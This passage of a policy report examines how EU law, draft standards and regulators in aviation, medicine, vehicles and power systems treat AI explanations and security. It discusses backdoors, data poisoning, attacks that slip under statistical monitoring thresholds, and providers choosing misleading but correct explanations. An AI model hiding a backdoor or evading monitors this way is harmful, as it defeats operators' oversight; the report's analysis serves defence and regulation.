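| 2 December 2027 | Articles 13 to 15, for stand-alone systems listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Articles 13 to 15, for systems in regulated products under Section A |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

In December 2026, therefore, no provider yet has a legal duty to comply with Articles 13 to 15. Article 86 appears to have applied since 2 August 2026, because the Omnibus did not postpone its chapter. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. A deployer could argue that the right covers no systems until then.

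Older systems may be exempt for much longer. If a provider lawfully sells one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A detector for a private power company that first went on sale in November 2027 could therefore still be sold unchanged ten years later. Infrastructure operators keep equipment for a long time, so this exemption may matter more to them than the delay.

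### Technical standards

The Act rarely specifies methods, so much depends on the standards that explain how to comply. The European Commission has asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write them. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists transparency, human oversight and cybersecurity among their topics. Following a standard is voluntary, but once the EU cites it in its Official Journal, the law presumes that a system built to the standard meets the corresponding requirements.

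The cybersecurity standard is CEN and CENELEC's prEN 18282, *Artificial intelligence – Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*. On 7 May 2026, more than eight months after the due date, the two organisations sent the draft to their national members for comment and a vote, a stage known as the enquiry. They plan to publish the standard on 12 January 2027.

The draft covers the five threats in Article 15 and has separate sections on how to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each one. None of its headings refers to explanation, but its definition of detection is broad enough to include explanation-based methods, because detection may rely on analysing a system's behaviour or finding deviations from expected operation. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider may use another and justify the choice in its documentation.

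Two parts of the draft could considerably affect explanation methods. Its section on adversarial testing includes a heading on assumptions about the attacker's knowledge. If the final standard requires tests against attackers who know the defence, most explanation-based detectors will lack the required evidence. The draft also defines confidentiality attacks as those that exploit a system's observable outputs, responses or interfaces. An explanation shown to a user is such an output, so a provider would have to consider what it reveals.

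The transparency standard, prEN 18229-2, is less advanced. StandICT.eu's entry for the *AI trustworthiness framework* describes it as a set of terms, concepts, requirements and guidance for organisations in any sector. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists it as under development. Two related standards have reached the draft stage. CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) covers logging, and DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), published in English by the German standards body, covers human oversight.

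| Standard | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published in 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Enquiry began in May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Enquiry began in May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | Under development |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | Draft issued in September 2026 |

To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to skip the final vote on a standard if the enquiry goes well. In that case, they will address comments from the enquiry in the next version. For example, if a national body objects that the cybersecurity draft neglects explanation, providers may be using the first version for some time before the standard changes.

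### The Court of Justice on explanations and trade secrets

The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already gives some people a right to an explanation. The leading case, the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), C-203/22, began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy.

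The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" and argued that trade secrecy protected the rest. An Austrian court found this explanation insufficient. When she tried to enforce that decision, a court in Vienna found clear signs that the information was also wrong, because it suggested that she had very good credit. The court's expert thought that, to check the explanation, she needed the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of other scores calculated by the same rule. The Vienna court then asked the EU's Court of Justice what the GDPR required.

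The Court ruled on 27 February 2025 that a person subject to such a decision is entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step is sufficient. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is a form of counterfactual explanation.

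A company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had excluded access as a rule whenever a trade secret was at stake, but the Court of Justice's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that national law may not do this.

The ruling covers decisions about individuals that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect them, so it does not help a grid operator or a driver. Two of its ideas are still useful for security. It requires an account of what the company actually did, which comes closer to demanding a faithful explanation than any of the four AI Act articles. It also lets an independent authority inspect details that might help an attacker if they were public.

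### When the party explaining has an interest in the result

A legal right to an explanation may achieve little if the company can choose which explanation to give. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt and colleagues (2022) consider situations where the party explaining a decision and the party receiving the explanation have opposing interests. They argue that no post-hoc explanation is uniquely correct, because different methods and settings give different results and there is no ground truth to compare them with. The company wants an accurate model and explanations that nobody can contest, and they argue that it has enough freedom to get both, even without designing anything to deceive a particular explanation method.

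A hypothetical model that shuts down a pump in a waterworks shows how this could happen. Its score is normally 0.1 but rises to 0.9 if the pump vibrates strongly or someone has entered a certain maintenance code, or both. One day both happen, and the model shuts the pump down. The operator asks the provider how much each feature contributed.

| How the provider calculates the contributions | Vibration | Maintenance code |
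|---|---|---|
| Remove each feature on its own | 0 | 0 |
| Add each feature on its own | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Average over both orders (Shapley value) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Add vibration first, then the code | 0.8 | 0 |

Every row is correct by its own definition. A provider could choose the last row to avoid admitting that anyone who can enter the code can stop the pump. It would not have to manipulate the model or the explanation software, so a search for tampering would find nothing.

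The argument is strongest for Article 86 and the GDPR, where the party that made or influenced a decision has to explain it to someone who may challenge it. The credit case is an example, although the explanation there was apparently false rather than strategically chosen from several true ones. The argument is weaker for Article 13, because the provider and deployer both want a system that works. Their interests still diverge if a fault could prevent a sale or lead to a lawsuit. An operator's own engineers have no reason to mislead themselves when they use explanations to look for attacks. Likewise, the researchers whose decision trees exposed shortcuts in intrusion detectors wanted to find faults.

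One possible reply to Bordt and colleagues is that the law can punish dishonest explanations. Under the amended AI Act, the Commission's AI Office can fine companies that give it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. This may deter false statements, but the office would struggle to prove that the last row of the table is misleading when the calculation is correct. It also supervises only certain systems, mainly those a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and leaves most others to national authorities.

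The AI Act does not impose a particular explanation method. Regulators could also fix the method and its settings before the provider knows the results, which would prevent the provider from picking the most convenient result. However, a fixed method would give a dishonest provider a single target when manipulating a model, and no method suits every kind of system.

Using inherently interpretable models, as Rudin prefers, is a more thorough solution. If the pump's operator can read the model's rules, they can see what the code does, and the provider has no separate explanation to choose. The provider can still choose which model to build, but it has to show the one it uses. This is mainly an option for tabular data.

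The counterfactuals suggested by the Court are useful because someone with access to the model can test them. But a provider can also choose which counterfactuals to present. For example, "The pump would have stopped even without the maintenance code" is true but hides the weakness. Inspectors should therefore be able to choose their own tests. An inspector who can run the model could enter the code while the pump is operating normally, see the score rise from 0.1 to 0.9, and discover the fault without relying on any explanation from the provider.

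## What do regulators of aircraft, medical devices, vehicles and power systems ask for?

The AI Act leaves aircraft and motor vehicles to sector-specific laws, and American hospitals and power companies follow US rules. Regulators in all four sectors rely mainly on testing, monitoring and safe fallbacks. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has the most detailed requirements for explanations, but it justifies them on grounds of safety rather than protection against attackers.

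NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary 2023 US guide for all sectors, lists "secure and resilient" and "explainable and interpretable" as separate items among its seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. A system can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, a short list of rules is easy to explain even if anyone on the network can change it. NIST connects the two indirectly, since it expects explainable systems to be easier to debug, monitor and audit. In a 2021 report on the principles of explainable AI, NIST also asks that an explanation correctly reflect how the system reached its output.

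### Aviation

In March 2024, EASA published Issue 2 of its concept paper on machine learning, a 283-page guide for companies that want to use the technology in aircraft, air traffic control or maintenance. According to the paper, engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators need to know in detail how the model works, while pilots, air traffic controllers and other users need an explanation that helps them with their current task.

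For the first audience, the company has to list everyone who needs an explanation and what they need it for. At a minimum, the explanations should clarify how inputs lead to outputs, help to find remaining bias and help to show that the model has no unintended behaviour. To the buyer, a backdoor is unintended behaviour, so the last aim is close to a security requirement, although EASA covers information security in a different chapter.

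The company also has to document its explanation methods. EASA's examples for image models include heatmaps, local approximations such as LIME, and images that strongly activate particular neurons. EASA calls them illustrative and expects better methods to emerge. That caution is sensible, because most heatmaps did poorly in the backdoor tests by Casper and colleagues.

What a user needs depends on how much authority the AI has. EASA sorts systems into levels.

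| Level | Role of the AI | Explanation for the user |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Improves the user's information, such as a better traffic display | Existing design rules are enough |
| 1B | Recommends a decision, such as where to divert | Needed to judge the recommendation |
| 2A | Carries out agreed tasks under the user's oversight | Needed, but must not take too much effort to absorb |
| 2B | Shares plans and tasks with the user, such as a virtual co-pilot | Needed to discuss and agree on a plan |
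| 3A | Works independently, but a person can override it | Enough to decide whether to override |
| 3B | Works without any user | None |

Only the first two rows may matter for some years. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, says in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that EASA does not expect to approve any Level 2 or 3A system before 2035. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois names runway-overrun alerts and traffic detection as likely first applications.

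EASA advises on when an AI system should explain its decisions. If the system is about to lower the landing gear, the crew should know beforehand, because this changes how the aircraft flies. In a time-critical situation, EASA sees no benefit in explaining a decision in real time, so the explanation can come later. EASA also counts pilot training as a kind of explanation, since pilots can use what they learn to work out why the system acted.

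Its advice on detail is less convincing for security. Under this advice, the company should consider how much users trust the system, because users with little trust may want more detail and trusting users may accept less. But trusting users are the most likely to accept a manipulated output.

EASA also requires the company to ensure that explanations are valid. This objective is the closest to faithfulness, but it is only one sentence long. EASA describes how a company might comply with most of the other objectives on explanations for users, but not with this one.

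Several of EASA's explainability objectives call for monitoring rather than explanations of outputs. The system should indicate how confident it is and check that its inputs stay within the range and distribution its developers designed it for. If they don't, the user has to learn this in time to act. For example, a camera system designed for daylight could warn the crew at dusk. Such monitoring may also catch a crude attack, but a faint alteration to an input can stay within the normal range and make the model more confident, as the altered elephant photograph did.

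The most effective safeguard may be a limit on where companies can use machine learning. Aviation engineers grade components from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. For now, EASA will not accept models trained on labelled data at levels A or B in an aircraft, and it will accept models trained on unlabelled data only at level D, where a failure has minor effects. These limits apply even if a company can explain its model well. EASA attributes them to limited experience and a lack of mature ways to meet its hardest objectives.

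### From advice to obligation

The concept paper is advice, but EASA can make it binding for a particular project. EASA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022) is a "special condition", an extra requirement for designs that existing rules do not adequately cover. EASA wrote it after receiving a proposal to build a neural network into an aircraft system, because its rules for small aeroplanes did not deal properly with explainability. The special condition requires the applicant to show that it meets every applicable objective in the first issue of the concept paper. EASA's AI roadmap confirms that the agency has applied its concept papers to certification projects in this way.

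*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out that EASA does not specify the tools and processes for meeting its objectives, so companies have to choose their own. This lets them adopt better explanation methods as they appear, but two applicants could also meet the same objective with evidence of very different quality.

In November 2025, EASA proposed general rules in NPA 2025-07. EASA describes them as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that respond to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. A second proposal will connect them to existing aviation law. EASA told Halldale that companies would have to define performance indicators, detect deviations and keep traceable records, and that explanations should help operators understand an AI system's limits and intervene safely.

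The proposal would also forbid safety-related systems from learning during operation. Developers would have to train new versions offline and introduce them through a documented process. EASA presents this as a way to control changes, but it would also prevent attackers from poisoning the model through the data it receives in flight. Intrusion detectors that operators retrain on live data lack this protection.

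EASA accepts that a company may not always be able to explain how a model works, and asks it to reduce the remaining risk by other means. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants a stricter rule. It told Halldale that black boxes are unsuitable for safety-critical aviation if nobody can understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. Read literally, this would exclude most neural networks. It would protect better against hidden behaviour, but today it would also rule out systems that measurably reduce accidents, such as a camera that detects other aircraft better than a pilot can.

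In 2026, EASA released a proposed Issue 3 of its concept paper, which extends the guidance to Level 3 systems and further types of AI, and took comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the agency was moving towards requirements for each area of aviation. NPA 2025-07 was still a proposal that month.

### Medical devices

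The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether most higher-risk medical devices may be sold in the US. In 2024, it published transparency principles for machine-learning devices with the Canadian and British regulators. The three agencies advise manufacturers to tell clinicians, patients and other affected people what a device is for, how well it performs and, when available, the logic behind its outputs. A manufacturer can therefore follow the principles even if its model has no understandable logic. Manufacturers should provide the information when people need it, such as during a particular step of their work or after an update.

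The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, covers what manufacturers should submit to the agency. It also covers managing a device throughout its life, including its user interface, risks and data (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*). According to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*, the FDA expects developers to describe the model's architecture, validate the model on representative groups of patients, address bias early and watch for falling performance after release.

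A description of the architecture does not explain why the model gave a particular patient a particular diagnosis. The main evidence is the model's performance. Relying on performance is reasonable, since heatmaps did little to protect clinicians from biased models in an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues. But validation can miss shortcuts like those DeGrave and colleagues found, because the shortcuts may also work in other hospitals.

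The FDA's draft guidance has a separate section on cybersecurity, which lists data poisoning, inputs designed to evade the model and theft of the model among the threats. *FDA AI-Enabled Device Software Guidance* (Chen, 2026) described the guidance as still a draft in May 2026. The FDA has put the final version on its B-list, which is for guidance it will publish if it has the resources. Even final FDA guidance is not legally binding.

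Some security duties are binding, however. Since 2023, US law has required manufacturers applying to sell a medical device that contains software and can connect to the internet to submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities and a list of the device's software components. They have no comparable legal duty to explain individual outputs, so a manufacturer with limited time will probably work on security first.

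### Vehicles

A car that drives itself on a motorway gives its driver little explanation. UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane while the driver does not have to watch the road. When the system reaches its limits, it has to ask the driver to take over. At that point, the driver needs to know that it is time to take over more urgently than why. If the driver does not respond, the car begins a manoeuvre to reduce the risk, normally by slowing to a stop. It must wait at least ten seconds after the request before starting this manoeuvre, unless there is a severe failure.

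The manufacturer must give the approval authority a more detailed account, including a description of the system, its safety concept and the ways it could fail. The authority then checks this account through audits and tests. Countries that apply the regulation will not approve such a system without this evidence. The United States does not use the UN approval system.

A separate UN regulation, No. 155, covers vehicle cybersecurity. It requires manufacturers to have processes for identifying risks, testing vehicles' security and monitoring vehicles on the road for attacks. It does not require them to explain a model's outputs. A carmaker could use attributions to check whether its sign classifier depends on stickers, but it could also test the classifier on signs with stickers.

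ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is a voluntary specification from the International Organization for Standardization for AI in the safety-related systems of road vehicles. It covers unsafe behaviour caused by inadequate model outputs, development errors and random hardware faults. Manufacturers that follow it have to build an assurance argument, which connects each safety claim to evidence such as data analysis and test results. An explanation can be part of this evidence, for example by showing that a pedestrian detector responds to people and not to the pavement. But the specification is about safety, and carmakers use other standards for deliberate attacks.

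### Power and industrial control

Operational technology means the computers and devices that control physical processes, such as those in power stations and waterworks. The main guide to using AI in these systems is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with other US agencies and partners from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guide is voluntary and does not replace any binding security duties that electricity companies have under other rules.

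CISA defines safety as the physical safety of people and property, and security as the protection of information and information systems. It also lists cyberattacks and a lack of explainability as separate risks. An attack might compromise the network or bypass safety measures, whereas an opaque model makes errors harder to diagnose and correct, which lengthens recovery. This suggests that explanations could serve security after an attack, because an operator that can identify the manipulated sensor or rule may be able to restart the plant sooner.

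The guide advises operators to request clear documentation of how the AI reaches its decisions and to explore interpretable models where possible. But it says it is an "open question" whether explanation techniques would be adequate for operational technology. The agencies therefore mostly recommend measures that work even if nobody can explain the model.

The guide suggests training staff to check the model's outputs against other evidence, such as vibration or temperature sensors, voltage readings or their own senses. If the attacker has not also tampered with the other sensor, this is a better check than a heatmap because the evidence does not come from the model under suspicion.

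The guide also describes an imaginary company that uses AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. It can monitor the predictions with statistical process control, a method from factory quality control that flags unusual values. A common rule raises an alarm when

$$|x-\mu|>3\sigma$$

where $x$ is the predicted downtime, $\mu$ its usual average and $\sigma$ its usual standard deviation. With an average of 10 hours and a standard deviation of 2, the company would investigate any prediction below 4 or above 16 hours. If the predictions follow a bell curve, 0.27 per cent of normal ones also trigger the alarm. For 100 generators with one prediction a day each, that makes about 99 false alarms a year, which a maintenance team can handle. But an attacker who lowered a prediction from 10 hours to 5 would not trigger the alarm.

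CISA advises operators to compare the expected number of false alarms with the number of real events. Operators also need to know which conditions make the AI unreliable and when to return to a system without AI.

Its advice on language models is stricter. Because they can produce plausible but false information, they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. A fluent explanation from the model does not solve this problem, since the explanation may also be false.

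Operators depend on suppliers for much of this information. CISA recommends contracts that require suppliers to disclose which AI features a product contains, where its models run and any sign that the AI can give improper advice. The operator should also be able to switch the AI features off. A small waterworks may lack the bargaining power to get these terms, and the guide gives it no legal right to them.

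### What regulators accept instead of an explanation

| Sector | Who receives an explanation | What can stand in for it | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Developers, certifiers, users and investigators | Limits on critical uses, monitoring, independent checks | Advice, unless a special condition applies |
| Medical devices | The FDA, clinicians and patients, if the logic is available | Validation and monitoring after release | Advice, but some cybersecurity duties are law |
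| Vehicles | Mainly the approval authority | Tests, audits and a safe stop | UN regulations bind where they apply; ISO/PAS 8800 is voluntary |
| Power and industrial control | Operators and auditors, where possible | Other sensors, limits and a return to systems without AI | Voluntary |

An independent check of an AI tool's outputs can make the reasons for those outputs almost irrelevant. EASA (2026) told a conference of aviation authorities that AI tools used by approved organisations may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their outputs. For example, if an AI system marks possible cracks in photographs of a fuselage but engineers inspect every panel anyway, a manipulated output cannot hide a crack from them. But if the engineers skip the panels that the AI has cleared, the airline is relying on the AI, and the tool needs qualification in proportion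 to the risk. The check is also not truly independent if the reviewer sees the AI's result first and just agrees with it, and EASA warns that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough.

Fallbacks limit the damage from an error whatever its cause. For example, if an AI system controls the cooling of an electrical transformer, a separate thermostat can switch the transformer off at 95 °C. The thermostat works equally well against a programming error, a poisoned model and a false sensor reading, as long as it has its own sensor. But it cannot stop an attacker from shortening the transformer's life by keeping it at 90 °C for months. An explanation might show that the AI was responding to the wrong signal, but an engineer could also discover the problem by comparing temperatures with those of previous years.

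Operators can also restrict the AI's access to the control network. CISA recommends sending data out of the network to the AI and giving the AI no permanent connection back in. An attacker who takes over the model can then give operators bad advice but has no permanent connection through which to open a valve. The operator loses some speed and automation, which may be acceptable for maintenance planning but not for a controller that has to react within milliseconds.

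### Records for investigators

After an accident, investigators need to know what the system did before they can work out why. EASA has the most extensive requirements for recording this. Recording should start no later than the AI system does and continue while the system operates. The records should let investigators reconstruct the order of inputs and outputs, the system's interaction with the user and any unexpected behaviour. On an aircraft, the memory has to survive a crash and keep its data for a long time without power. If necessary, the records should include voice communications or images of what people did at their workstations.

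UN Regulation No. 157 requires a much shorter record. The car must store events such as the system's activation, requests for the driver to take over, emergency manoeuvres and detected collisions, each with its time and, where appropriate, its reason. Investigators must also be able to identify the software version in use, and the manufacturer must protect the data against manipulation. Investigators can tell from this record whether the driver or the car was in control, but the regulation does not require the car to store the camera images that would show why it misread a sign.

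For power and industrial systems, CISA recommends logging the time, inputs and outputs of AI decisions for compliance and forensic analysis. The AI should have its own identity in the logs, so that investigators can tell its actions from those of a person or an ordinary program. In medicine, US law requires manufacturers to report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, but the report need not include a complete record of the model's inputs.

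A log of inputs and outputs lets investigators produce an explanation later. With the original input and the exact version of the model, they can run the model again with part of the input changed, for example with a suspicious sticker removed from an image, and see whether the output changes. Because they have weeks rather than the seconds a pilot or driver had, they can also compare several explanation methods. Language models are harder to replay because, as CISA notes, developers usually build in some randomness, so the same input may produce a different answer.

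Complete logs also create a security risk. Measurements from a plant can help an attacker plan a more precise attack, and CISA warns about collecting such data in one place. Leaving inputs out of the logs would avoid this risk but could remove evidence of what caused an accident. If the cause was a backdoor, the trigger would be in the inputs, and a record of only the time of each handover to the driver would not show it.
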